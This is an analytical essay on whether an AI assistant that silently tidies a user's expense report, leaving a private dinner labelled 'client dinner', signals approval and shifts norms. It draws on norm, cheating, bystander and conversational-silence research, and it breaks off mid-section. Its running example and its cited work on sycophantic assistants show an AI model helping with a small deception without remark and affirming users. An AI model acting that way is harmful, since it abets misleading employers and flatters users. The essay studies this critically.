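# When an AI assistant's silence about minor wrongdoing is taken as approval

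## A padded expense claim and the terms needed to discuss it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that carry out requests written in ordinary language. People use them for much of their everyday paperwork, some of which contains small wrongs, such as a private meal on an expense claim or a copied paragraph in an essay. An assistant may do the work without commenting on the wrong. People judge what is normal partly by how others behave and respond, so the lack of comment might lead users to think the conduct is common or acceptable. If it does, and if enough people use assistants this way, the conduct could become more common.

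One case will serve throughout. An employee comes back from a three-day trip, pastes her receipts into an assistant and asks for a tidy expense report. One line reads "Tuesday, client dinner, $62". Her employer pays for meals with clients and does not pay for private ones, and she knows it. (Some firms pay for a travelling employee's dinner whoever is at the table. There the line would carry the wrong label, but nobody would lose money by it.)

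"Can you sort these by category and fix the total?" she writes. "The Tuesday dinner was actually with a friend, not a client, but it was all the same trip." The assistant could answer: "I've grouped the meals, put the dates in one format and corrected the total, which was off by $9." The dinner is still listed as a client meal. This is silent help, which means doing what the user asks without mentioning the wrongdoing involved, even if the assistant comments on other things.

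It could also answer, "Done, and the total is now correct. You said Tuesday's dinner was with a friend, so it probably shouldn't go down as a client meal." She might agree and ask the assistant to take it out, or she might tell it to leave the line alone. Either way, the assistant has made a remark, a short statement that names the problem. A remark can come with or without the finished report.

Or the assistant could decline by saying, "I can't list Tuesday's dinner as a client meal, because you've told me it wasn't one. I've tidied everything else and left that line out." "It's sixty-two dollars," she writes. The assistant replies, "I know, but the label would still be false." This is a refusal of a single line, though an assistant could refuse the whole report. Most refusals include a remark, but they also leave the employee to write the false line herself.

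### Norms, and beliefs about norms

The effect of silent help on the employee depends on what she believes about other people. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. At the employee's firm, the descriptive norm is what her colleagues put on their claims, and the injunctive norm is what they would think of someone who charged the firm for dinner with a friend. People confuse the two because approved conduct is often the usual conduct. They have different reasons for following each, since what others do is evidence about what works, while what others approve of brings the prospect of praise or blame.

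Cialdini and colleagues showed the difference in a hospital parking garage. Most people disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was fixed. The researchers changed the descriptive norm by either strewing the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers and cups or clearing it, and then left a handbill under each driver's windscreen wiper. In the littered garage, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Some of the 139 drivers had first seen a passer-by, who worked for the researchers, drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Of these drivers, 54% littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% of the others. So in the clean garage, drivers who had seen someone litter were less likely to litter themselves, although this difference was too small to be statistically significant on its own. Cialdini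 and colleagues took the overall pattern as support for their view that a norm guides people's conduct mainly when something has drawn their attention to it. An employee sorting receipts after a long day may not be thinking about any norm.

Her belief about what others do or approve of is a perceived norm, and it can be mistaken. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, such perceptions rarely match how people around the perceiver behave. People form them from the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group and signals from institutions. An assistant's reply is hard to place among these sources. It reads like one colleague talking, but it comes from a large company's product, and the employee may suppose that the product has dealt with thousands of expense reports.

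The worry with expense claims is that people privately reject a practice but suppose that most others accept it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People can also make the opposite mistake and think their peers are stricter than they are. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri mentions a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

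Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, builds social norms entirely out of beliefs and preferences of this sort. A norm exists, on this account, when enough people believe that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the two beliefs that matter for each individual:

- an *empirical expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the group follows the norm in situations of this kind;
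- a *normative expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the group expects her to follow it, and perhaps will punish her if she does not.

She prefers to conform if both conditions hold, but may not otherwise, so her preference is conditional. "Sufficiently large" has no fixed value and varies from person to person. Suppose the employee keeps her claims honest as long as she thinks at least 60% of her colleagues do the same. If her estimate falls from 90% to 70%, her claims stay the same. If it falls from 65% to 55%, she loses one of her reasons for honesty, even though this fall is half as large.

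Her own opinion of padding need not change. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Someone's disapproval of bribery there is a poor guide to whether they will pay a bribe. Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which need not depend on expectations about others. Some employees would never charge a private dinner to the firm, whatever their colleagues did. They follow a moral rule, and a change in their perceived norms would not alter it.

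Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" only for things like fashions and fads, which people follow because they want to do as others do. Cialdini and colleagues use the term more broadly, for what most people do for whatever reason. The broader sense fits padded expense claims better, because hardly anyone pads a claim in order to match others.

### What makes wrongdoing minor

Minor wrongdoing is conduct that breaks a rule or a duty and does each victim little harm. Criminal law draws a similar line. The Maine Legislature's *De minimis infractions*, a section of the state's criminal code that dates from 1975, lets a judge dismiss a prosecution if the harm was "too trivial to warrant the condemnation of conviction". A judge may also dismiss if the conduct fell within "a customary license or tolerance" that the person affected had not expressly refused and that does not defeat the purpose of the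 law.

These excuses differ because a trivial harm is still a wrong, though a small one, whereas a customary tolerance is close to permission. If people come to tolerate something they used to mind, the case for calling it a wrong weakens, even though the loss is the same size. Maine's judges must also file written reasons whenever they dismiss a case under this section, so they cannot let a small matter go in silence.

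The dinner fits the definition easily. The employee breaks her firm's rule, and the firm loses $62. Repetition would change that, because the same firm would bear every loss. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, lists "mischaracterized expenses" as one form of expense reimbursement fraud. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), expense reimbursement schemes appear in 306 of the 2,402 cases that its members had investigated, or 13%. The median loss was $36,000, equal to about 580 dinners at $62 each, and the schemes typically ran for 18 months before anyone noticed. Firms don't call in fraud examiners over a single dinner, so these figures describe claims that had already become serious and don't show how many small claims never grow into larger fraud.

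An uncredited paragraph in a student's essay is harder to judge. Since 2010, British universities have been able to use Tennant and Rowell's *Plagiarism Reference Tariff*, a points system based on a national consultation that considers more than length. One copied paragraph scores 105 points for extent. If a first-year student copied it into an ordinary assignment, the tariff adds 100 for a first offence, 70 for level of study and 30 for the weight of the assignment. The total of 305 brings a formal warning or, at worst, a zero with the chance to resubmit with no reduction in the mark. The same paragraph scores 570 if it appears in the dissertation of a postgraduate on a third offence, holds an idea central to the work, and has been reworded to avoid detection. The available penalties then run up to expulsion. Whether the paragraph is minor therefore depends mostly on facts outside the text,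 such as the student's record, which an assistant that polishes the essay will often have no way of knowing.

In the case of a shared streaming password, the victim's attitude changed. In 2017 Netflix tweeted "Love is sharing a password." *Party's over* (Morris, 2023) recounts that in January 2023 the company told shareholders that more than 100 million households were sharing accounts, that its terms limited use to one household, and that free sharing would end within weeks. Netflix now states that an account is for people who live together, and in many countries it sells an extra slot for anyone else. A subscriber who gave her brother the password in 2017 broke the written terms, but she could point out that the company had advertised its tolerance of sharing. The same act is a minor wrong today because the company has expressly refused to allow it.

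Password sharing also shows that "little harm" has to mean the harm of one breach. In early trials in Costa Rica, Chile and Peru, Netflix charged $2 to $3 for an additional member, which gives a rough idea of how much one sharer avoids paying. A Citibank report that Morris cites estimated that password sharing could cost the streaming industry up to $25 billion a year.

A guest who tells a host that the dry, overcooked lamb was delicious does almost no harm, but it is unclear whether the guest has broken any duty, which is the other half of the definition. Kant raised the question of untruths told purely out of politeness and did not answer it. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers finds that significant, because Kant would surely have said such lies were wrong if he had been convinced they were. The psychologist Emma Levine, in *Community standards of deception*, found that people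 consider deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm.

Timing matters a good deal in such judgements. Chicago Booth, the business school, quotes one of Levine's participants on whether friends should say that an outfit looks bad. The participant wanted to hear the truth at home, with time to change, but not once the evening had begun. The lamb can no longer be fixed, so on this view the guest has probably done nothing wrong, and an assistant that helps with a gushing thank-you note has no wrongdoing to stay silent about. It would be different if the host had asked whether to serve the same dish at a wedding.

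### The argument in five premises

Parts of the argument about silence predate today's assistants. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, argued that a robot that implies it is willing to break a norm can weaken that norm, much as a person who condones the breach would. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) raises a similar concern about assistants that people now consult for advice, whose seemingly neutral replies "can still function as implicit affirmation" of what a user has done. The argument applies to the expense claim as follows.

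1. **Assistants often give silent help.** They tidy the report and do not mention the dinner.
2. **Users take the silence as information about what is accepted or common.** The employee reads it as tacit approval, meaning approval that people infer from the absence of an objection, or as a sign that such dinners turn up on plenty of claims.
3. **This changes their perceived norms.** She now thinks that more of her colleagues charge private meals to the firm, or that fewer of them would mind.
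4. **Changed perceptions change conduct.** After her next trip she claims for a dinner that she would otherwise have paid for herself.
5. **Across very many users, this changes what is normal.** Padding becomes more common and colleagues object to it less, including colleagues who have never used an assistant.

The argument depends on every step. The employee might take the silence as information about the assistant alone. She would then conclude that it ignores dinners, but her view of her colleagues would not change, so the third premise would not follow from the second. Or she might come to believe that half the office pads its claims and still pay for her own meals, either because her threshold is low or because her honesty never depended on what her colleagues did. In that case, the fourth premise fails for her.

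The last premise is about actual norms, whereas the two before it are about one person's beliefs and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme example of norms changing, without any machines involved. A large band of thieves moves into a strictly honest community, and the residents stop expecting honesty from one another and eventually see no reason to be honest themselves.

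People who find the five premises convincing usually want to add that assistants should therefore speak up. That is a practical claim and needs its own support. A remark would have to do more good than silence, and enough good to justify irritating users and suspecting some who have done nothing wrong. Someone could also accept the practical claim and reject all five premises. They might think that an assistant should not put "client dinner" on a report when the user has just said there was no client, even if the user learns nothing from its silence and never pads a claim again.

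## How other people's conduct and silence affect small dishonesty

Psychologists and economists have tested the fourth premise, that changed perceptions change conduct, far more than the other four. Much of their work predates AI assistants. Some of the clearest experiments are about littering. Almost everybody disapproves of it, one dropped handbill does little harm, and people do it when they think nobody is looking.

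### Litter, and signs that somebody minds

After the parking garage experiment, Cialdini and colleagues ran four more. At an amusement park, they gave handbills to 358 visitors who were about to turn onto a path without bins, and varied how many handbills already lay there. On a clean path, 18% of visitors dropped theirs. With 8 or 16 handbills on the ground, about 40% did, and with only one, 10% did. The researchers had predicted that a single handbill would lead to less littering than a clean path, because one piece of litter makes people notice how clean everything else is.

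The fall from 18% to 10% could have been chance, so they tried again with a more noticeable piece of litter. In a women's dormitory, 484 residents found a flier in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7% dropped the flier. When a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind lay there alone, 3.6% did, and when the rind lay among plenty of other rubbish, 26.7% did. The fall from 10.7% to 3.6% was statistically significant, but the effect may not be reliable. A replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) also found that the surroundings affected littering, but in that study a single piece of litter could lead people to litter too.

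The fourth experiment is closer to the question of silence. One day during the original garage study, wind blew the litter against a wall, as if somebody had swept it there, and almost nobody littered. The researchers then repeated the study with 127 new visitors, switching every two hours between litter swept into three piles and litter left scattered. When a passer-by dropped a handbill in front of them, 18% of visitors littered if the existing litter was in piles and 45% if it was scattered. When the passer-by only walked past, the piles made almost no difference (29% against 33%).

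Both floors held the same litter, so they gave the same evidence of what people do there, but the piles were also evidence that somebody disapproved. A remark about the Tuesday dinner would resemble the piles, because it shows an objection without telling the employee how many colleagues pad their claims. Silent help shows no objection, but it also gives no evidence that other people pad their claims. The drivers could see that many others had already broken the rule, whereas an employee looking at her expense report sees only her own claims.

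In the last experiment, the researchers put handbills on the cars of 259 library visitors. Visitors dropped 10% of the handbills that asked them not to litter and 25% of those that recommended the local art museum. The rates for handbills about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in between, rising in that order. Students had rated the same three norms, in the same order, as progressively less close to the norm against littering. Reminding people of a related duty may therefore reduce littering, although only the difference between the two extremes was significant by itself. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* later reported that drawing attention to disapproval reduced littering in both clean and littered places, even when people had seen the reminder somewhere else, while drawing attention to what others do had a much narrower effect.

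All of this happened outdoors, where the researchers could not check what their subjects were thinking about. They conceded that a lone piece of litter might discourage littering by reminding people that society disapproves of it, rather than that everyone else had kept the place clean. People also gain very little from littering, while a padded claim pays $62.

### Lying for money

Economists study lying for money with games in which nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can estimate how much a group lied from its combined reports. Gächter and Schulz, in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die twice in a cup and report the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. The average claim would be 2.5 units if everyone were honest and 5 if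 everyone lied as much as possible.

Reporting the better of the two rolls is a tempting halfway point. The student names a number that did come up, though perhaps on the wrong throw. If everybody did this, 11 of the 36 possible pairs of rolls would produce a claim of 5, and the average claim would be 3.47.

The researchers compared claims with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. Students from countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed an average of 3.17 units. Those from countries with more rule-breaking claimed 3.53, almost exactly the average expected if everyone reported the better of two rolls. Since a six earned nothing, anyone who reported one had presumably rolled it, so multiplying the share of sixes by six gives an estimate of the share of students who were fully honest. This estimate ranged from 4.3% to 87% across the countries,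 with an average of 49%, and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The estimated share who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled averaged 16% and was unrelated to rule-breaking.

So where cheating was widespread, more people bent the rule, but no more of them lied outright. The client dinner is a case of bending, because the dinner did take place and cost $62, and only the label is false. An employee who would never invent a receipt might still feel able to mislabel a real expense.

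By contrast, *Honest Mistake or Perhaps Not* reports that seeing more cheating by peers led to major dishonesty, while reminders of the rules reduced only minor dishonesty. The evidence doesn't settle whether other people's conduct affects minor or major lies more.

A comparison of countries also cannot establish that the surrounding dishonesty made the students less honest. Gächter and Schulz took their index from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, so these students could not have produced the corruption it measured. But countries with little corruption also tend to be richer, better governed and more individualist, and any of these might affect honesty. Someone who grows up among bribes for twenty years also learns far more about other people than someone who reads one reply from an assistant.

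### Students who think everyone cheats

Donald McCabe and Linda Trevino surveyed about 6,000 undergraduates on 31 American campuses for *Academic Dishonesty* (1993) and found that students' beliefs about their peers' behaviour were the strongest predictor of their own cheating. In a later survey of nine larger campuses (1997), the strongest influence was how much students thought their peers would disapprove. The first finding concerns a descriptive norm (what peers do) and the second an injunctive norm (what peers approve of). If a student infers anything from an assistant's silence, it seems more likely to be about disapproval, because the assistant has reacted, or failed to react, to what she did.

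*Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combined 38 studies of 24,181 students. The correlation between students' own cheating and the cheating they perceived among their peers was 0.37, which means that about 14% of the variation in cheating goes along with the perception. This correlation is large for the field, ranking fourth among 51 average effects from meta-analyses of academic dishonesty. It came close behind the habit of making excuses for cheating, such as "everyone else is doing it".

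The estimate is less precise than it looks. Zhao and colleagues removed 36 results as outliers to reach 43 reasonably consistent ones. They also report a correlation of 0.40 with the outliers included, so removing them did not create the correlation, but it did hide how widely the studies disagree. The correlation was stronger in collectivist countries and weaker in religious ones. It did not differ between North America and elsewhere, or by year of publication in papers going back to 1941.

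A correlation of this kind has at least two explanations that don't support the premise. People who cheat tend to assume that others are like them, so cheating may produce the perception that others cheat. They may also have friends who cheat, in which case they are reporting what they see. To test whether the perception changes conduct, an experiment has to change only the perception.

### What happens when researchers change the information

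*Conforming with peers in honesty and cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2022) reports an online experiment on honesty with 815 people. In each round, participants thought of a digit, saw a random digit on the screen, and could claim 50 cents if the two matched. An honest player would expect 4 matches in 40 rounds, but participants claimed an average of 10.8 matches.

Halfway through, 329 of them guessed how many matches another participant had claimed and then saw the true number. For every extra match this peer had claimed, they claimed 0.1 more in the second half. Someone who saw a peer with 12 claims rather than 2 would therefore make about one more claim, worth 50 cents, in the next 20 rounds. Peers were assigned at random, so the effect is real, but it is small. Participants who saw that their peer was more honest than they expected claimed fewer matches. This was the more common case,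 as 58% had overestimated their peer's dishonesty. Learning that a peer was less honest than expected seemed to have 1.7 times the effect of learning the opposite, but the difference was not significant.

These participants learned an exact number about a real person doing the same task. An assistant that tidies a report without comment gives no such number, so it would be surprising if it influenced people more.

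Messages about a whole group have had even less effect. In *Requiem for a Nudge*, Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi (2020) had 1,200 Americans play a similar game with a six-sided die and a 10-cent bonus for each match. Most of them first read a true statement about earlier participants, for instance that the great majority had been honest, or that only a small minority approved of dishonesty. Honest players would report a match 17% of the time. People who read no statement reported a match 45% of the time. In the four groups that read a statement, the rate ranged from 41% to 47%, with no significant differences.

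A follow-up with 217 people suggested why. The statements had not changed how socially appropriate people thought lying was, so the third premise failed and the fourth was not tested. All the statements favoured honesty, so the results don't show whether a hint that cheating is normal would have more effect. It might, since some participants misremembered the dishonest minority in the statement as a majority, and those who failed the memory check had about a third higher odds of reporting a match. They may have cheated because they had misread the norm, or misremembered it because they wanted to cheat.

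A laboratory experiment with 340 students in Nottingham did change their perceptions of others' conduct. Each student drew a chip worth £4 or £10, with a one in ten chance of £10, and reported their own draw. Beforehand, the experimenters asked some students to imagine that few earlier participants had reported £10, and others to imagine that many had. On average, the first group estimated that 41% had actually done so, and the second group estimated 62%. The second group then reported £10 slightly less often, 49% of the time against 55%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of less than about 15 percentage points, so a modest influence like the one Isler and Gächter measured could have gone undetected.

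Many accounts of contagious cheating rely instead on an experiment by Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in which students watched an actor cheat openly. This report gives it no weight because Harvard found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, and a journal retracted a 2012 paper by Gino, Dan Ariely and others because it contained fabricated data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating anything.

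Without it, a weak form of the fourth premise still holds. Learning about other people's dishonesty can make someone a little more dishonest, on average, when the sums are small and over a few minutes. Bicchieri's account of thresholds offers one reason the average effect might be small. Most people may be far from the point at which their estimate of how others behave would change what they do, though a few could still change a great deal.

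### Witnesses who do nothing

The information so far has been about what other people do, but a person who stays silent may have merely watched and done nothing wrong. Bystander researchers study this silence directly, though they mostly examine its effect on other witnesses and seldom on the wrongdoer.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the questionnaire.

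The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in three of those groups. If each person had been as likely to report it as people were when alone, the chance that none of the three would do so was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so somebody should have reported it in nearly every group.

The two standard explanations are diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance. Diffusion of responsibility means that each witness feels less obliged to act because others could. In pluralistic ignorance, each person is uneasy but keeps a calm face while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Pluralistic ignorance better fits what the silent students said afterwards. They had decided that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple thought it was a truth gas meant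 to make them answer honestly. A fire would also have threatened them personally, so leaving it to somebody else made little sense.

Another experiment by the same two psychologists isolated diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until one of them seemed to have a seizure. The students could not see or hear how other listeners reacted, so the others' calm could not have misled them. Among those who believed they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before it ended. That fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four.

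Both mechanisms probably have a stronger effect when the wrong is small than when it is violent. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. Other people's presence reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger is easier to recognise. A doubtful line on a colleague's expenses is not alarming, and whoever notices it can easily assume that the accounts department will deal with it.

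Street cameras give a more cheerful picture. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Intervention was more likely when more people were there. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because a crowd can make each person less likely to act and still make it more likely that someone does. If a lone witness would step in 75% of the time and each of ten witnesses would do so only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten steps in is 89%. (The calculation assumes that they decide independently, which the students in the smoky room plainly did not.)

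Pluralistic ignorance also occurs without an emergency. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found that Princeton students in general thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they were, so they were misjudging one another. Over a term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, while the women's did not. This is some evidence that people who privately disagree with a norm can move towards it because they wrongly believe others accept it, although the study did not look at dishonesty.

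### What an objection does

If silence can sustain a mistaken norm, speaking up should weaken it. The best-known experiments on this concern racism, which is more serious than small dishonesty. In *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice* (1991), Fletcher Blanchard and colleagues had an interviewer stop students on a college campus and ask how the college should respond to racist incidents. Another student, who was working with the researchers, answered first. Participants who heard her condemn racism then expressed much stronger opposition to it than those who heard her condone it. *Condemning and Condoning Racism* (1994) found a similar difference when participants answered in private, so they were not just trying to make a good impression on her.

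One stranger's opinion was enough to produce a difference between the two groups, which is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to comment on wrongdoing. But condoning racism aloud goes well beyond saying nothing about it, so the gap between the groups probably overstates the effect of a remark compared with silence. The researchers also recorded only opinions given within minutes and did not track anyone's conduct.

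Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark (2006) studied people who had themselves just done something objectionable. In *Standing Up for a Change*, white participants looked at photographs with short descriptions and said what they inferred about each person. Some of the material invited stereotyped answers about Black people. A supposed partner at another computer then objected to these answers, in mild or hostile terms, or raised no objection. Participants who had met with an objection gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards, whether the partner was Black or white and however hostile the message. They felt worse about themselves, and they also liked the partner less, especially after a hostile message. (People sometimes resist moral criticism outright, which is one of the costs of offering it.)

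This experiment comes closer than the others to comparing a remark with silent help. The objection improved people's later answers, but it is unclear whether the lack of one made them worse, because nobody measured how people answered without a partner. The results are therefore compatible with silence being harmless, merely a missed chance to do some good.

An objection to what somebody has just done may also work better than a general appeal to morality. In a 2008 experiment, people who had the chance to cheat on a test reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles if they had first received a moral reminder. Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment for a study in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who received the reminder reported 0.11 more puzzles, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the reminders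 that reduced minor dishonesty in *Honest Mistake or Perhaps Not* were about rules. An objection such as "It probably shouldn't go down as a client meal" refers to a particular line and a particular rule, so it seems more likely to work than a paragraph on integrity at the foot of every expense report.

### A conversation with no crowd

The employee and her assistant are alone, so diffusion of responsibility in its usual form is ruled out, because the assistant has no other witnesses to leave the matter to. (This might be different if several AI agents shared the task.) Her manager and the accounts department will later see the claim for "client dinner, $62", but only the assistant has heard about the friend. The reassuring finding from the street cameras doesn't apply either, because no other witness can speak up if the assistant says nothing.

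Pluralistic ignorance fits a little better, although it normally involves a group whose members misread one another, and a chat offers a single reaction from something outside her firm. Still, two calm strangers were enough to keep nine out of ten students in a smoky room. The strangers never said the smoke was harmless but simply carried on, as the assistant does when it corrects the total and leaves the label alone. However, they were apparently breathing the same smoke, so their calm was some evidence that it was safe, whereas an assistant risks nothing if the claim turns out to be a problem. The students also didn't know what the smoke was, while the employee knows exactly who was at dinner. She may only be unsure whether people at her firm would mind. The assistant's calm might lead her to think they wouldn't, but it adds little if she already knows they would.

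If the assistant helps silently, it brings no norm to mind, so the employee's beliefs about her colleagues may not affect that claim at all. A remark would make her think about the rule, but it might also make her think about how many others ignore it, and that thought increased littering in a garage that was already littered.

The mechanism Czopp and colleagues studied needs the least adapting to AI assistants. It requires only two parties and an on-screen message about something one of them has just done. However, their participants believed that the partner who objected was a person.

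## When saying nothing counts as approval

When a pocket calculator adds $62 to an expense total, nobody takes this as approval of the dinner. If an accountant who knew about the friend added it without comment, the employee might well think the accountant approved. The second premise, that users take silence as information about what is accepted or common, looks plausible only if an assistant is more like the accountant than the calculator. Philosophers have tried to work out when silence supports a conclusion like the employee's, but they have mostly considered conversations between people.

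### What makes silence informative

In *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction*, Sanford Goldberg argues that people in a conversation may presume that a listener who hears a claim and does not object accepts it, unless they have evidence otherwise. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity in which each person contributes what the others need at that point. When someone makes a claim, the others need to know if a listener thinks it false. A listener who silently rejects the claim is being uncooperative, because the others are left relying on it. Anyone who knows how conversations work can see this, so a speaker can expect listeners to voice disagreement and can treat their silence as acceptance.

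Klieber's *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024) illustrates this with two Queen fans, Charly and Burcu. Charly says that the band's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing. Charly is then likely to end up with two false beliefs, one about the single and one about what Burcu thinks.

Goldberg allows many exceptions. The presumption fails if the listener is one face in a large crowd, if speaking would be rude or dangerous, if the speaker is a stranger on a train who won't stop talking, or if the matter is too trivial to be worth correcting. Together, the presumption and its exceptions suggest that silence is good evidence of approval when three conditions hold:

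- the silent party noticed the thing in question;
- it could have objected at little cost;
- others would expect it to object if it disapproved.

If any of these fails, the silence has an obvious explanation other than approval. The employee's inference depends on whether she thinks they hold, and she may be wrong about that.

The condition about the burden of objecting has a political history. Pettit (1994), in *Enfranchising Silence*, defended freedom of speech partly on the ground that when people are free to object, staying silent becomes a way of agreeing. Pettit (2018), in *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, adds that this freedom needs legal protection. He imagines a society in which the upper class could stop the lower class from speaking at any time but is too indulgent to do it. The lower class can speak only because of the upper class's goodwill, so their silence could still come from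 caution.

Goldberg thinks it goes too far to call silence an act of agreement, because people who stay silent usually don't intend to communicate anything. He compares silence to one of Grice's cases, in which a parent leaves a broken vase where the other parent will find it. The second parent learns what the child did, although nobody has told them. The weaker view that silence can be evidence suits AI assistants better, because it applies whether or not the assistant means anything by staying silent.

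Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that people have a duty to correct false or harmful claims, but a limited one, because nobody could correct them all. The duty weakens if somebody else has already objected. If one guest says that a restaurant closes at 11 and another corrects her, the other guests don't need to. The duty is stronger for people with more authority. A paediatrician has more of a duty than most people to speak up about the safety of vaccines, partly because others are more likely to listen. Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger in which automated Twitter accounts rebuked people for racist abuse. People used significantly fewer racist slurs after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers.

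Silence from an expert, or from the only party who knows the facts (here, the assistant), is therefore better evidence of approval than silence from a bystander.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects Goldberg's presumption altogether. People often hold back an objection so that others will listen to the next one, as parents do with teenagers. They may also lack the power to object safely, be shy, or come from a culture that discourages open disagreement. Even within one culture, silence can signal assent on one occasion and dissent on another. People are also often just tired or thinking about a sick relative, and Lackey remarks that she hardly knows when her own family are preoccupied. Because the reasons for silence vary so much and are so hard to see, she doubts that silence in general supports any conclusion.

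Goldberg could treat most of these reasons as exceptions. Lackey replies that exceptions should be rare, whereas differences in power, mood and culture are present in every conversation. She is also unpersuaded by his quotations from campaigners who equate silence with consent. Those campaigners were urging people to speak out, which would have been unnecessary if people who disagreed usually said so.

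Silence can even express disapproval. When Klieber's parents announced that they planned to marry, her grandfather said nothing. They never married, and her mother gives his silence as a crucial reason. Tanesini (2018) argues in *Eloquent Silences* that people who use silence to communicate are usually signaling that something is wrong with the exchange, as a dissident does by refusing to answer an interrogator.

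These objections seem strong to me against a general presumption that silence means approval, but much weaker in a particular case where the observer can rule out other explanations for the silence.

 Ruling them out is the job of the three conditions.

### Silence inside a reply

When an assistant is silent about something, it still replies, often at length, but leaves that thing out. Swanson (2016) studies such omissions in *Omissive Implicature*. If people expect someone to object and the person does not, the omission conveys that the person lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to object, but it does not convey why. Swanson describes diners who would each like hot sauce but don't want to send the waiter on a special trip. As the pause lengthens, they all come to treat it as settled that nobody wants anything.

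On this account, the employee can conclude at most that the assistant had no sufficient reason to mention the dinner. It might have found nothing wrong, its developers might have trained it to comment only on serious matters, or her firm might have told it to stick to formatting. But the reply also reported that the total was off by $9, so she could reasonably assume that the assistant would have caught a $62 error too.

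Goldberg's presumption is about claims, and the employee's only claim about the dinner, that it was with a friend, is true. The questionable part is what her message takes for granted. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explains that saying something that requires an assumption is usually enough to add that assumption to the conversation. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" takes for granted that Fred has children, and if nobody objects, the conversation goes on as if everyone had agreed that he does. Lewis calls this accommodation and contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and doesn't change the count to four by walking.

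Suppose the employee had written, "Put Tuesday with the other meals the firm covers." The word "other" makes sense only if the firm covers Tuesday's dinner. If the assistant moves the line without comment, it has accommodated that assumption, and her next request can build on it. To challenge it, the assistant would have to interrupt the task and dispute something she never stated outright. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models leave users' assumptions unchallenged.

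Lewis notes, however, that people may take something for granted only for the sake of the argument, so they can accommodate an assumption without believing it. In his example of a master and a slave, whatever the master calls permissible becomes permissible, because the master has the authority to decide. Neither the employee nor the assistant has that authority over the firm's money, so their conversation can proceed as if the dinner were claimable without making it so. A manager who knowingly signed such claims for years might come closer to permitting them, which would resemble the customary tolerance in Maine's criminal code.

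Some evidence suggests that people infer agreement when a conversation carries on. Namkje Koudenburg, of the University of Groningen, found that a brief silence after someone gives an opinion can make the speaker think that others disagree. But if someone says that women are worthless as leaders and the conversation continues as if nothing had happened, people infer that the others share the opinion. An assistant that helps without comment resembles the second case, because it replies promptly and gets on with the work. Pausing could hardly convey its disapproval, since the pause would look like a slow connection. However, these findings are about conversations between people, and an opinion invites a response more clearly than a request to sort receipts does.

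### Four silent parties

A calculator meets none of the conditions. It receives the number 62 but no information about who was at dinner, it can't object, and nobody expects it to.

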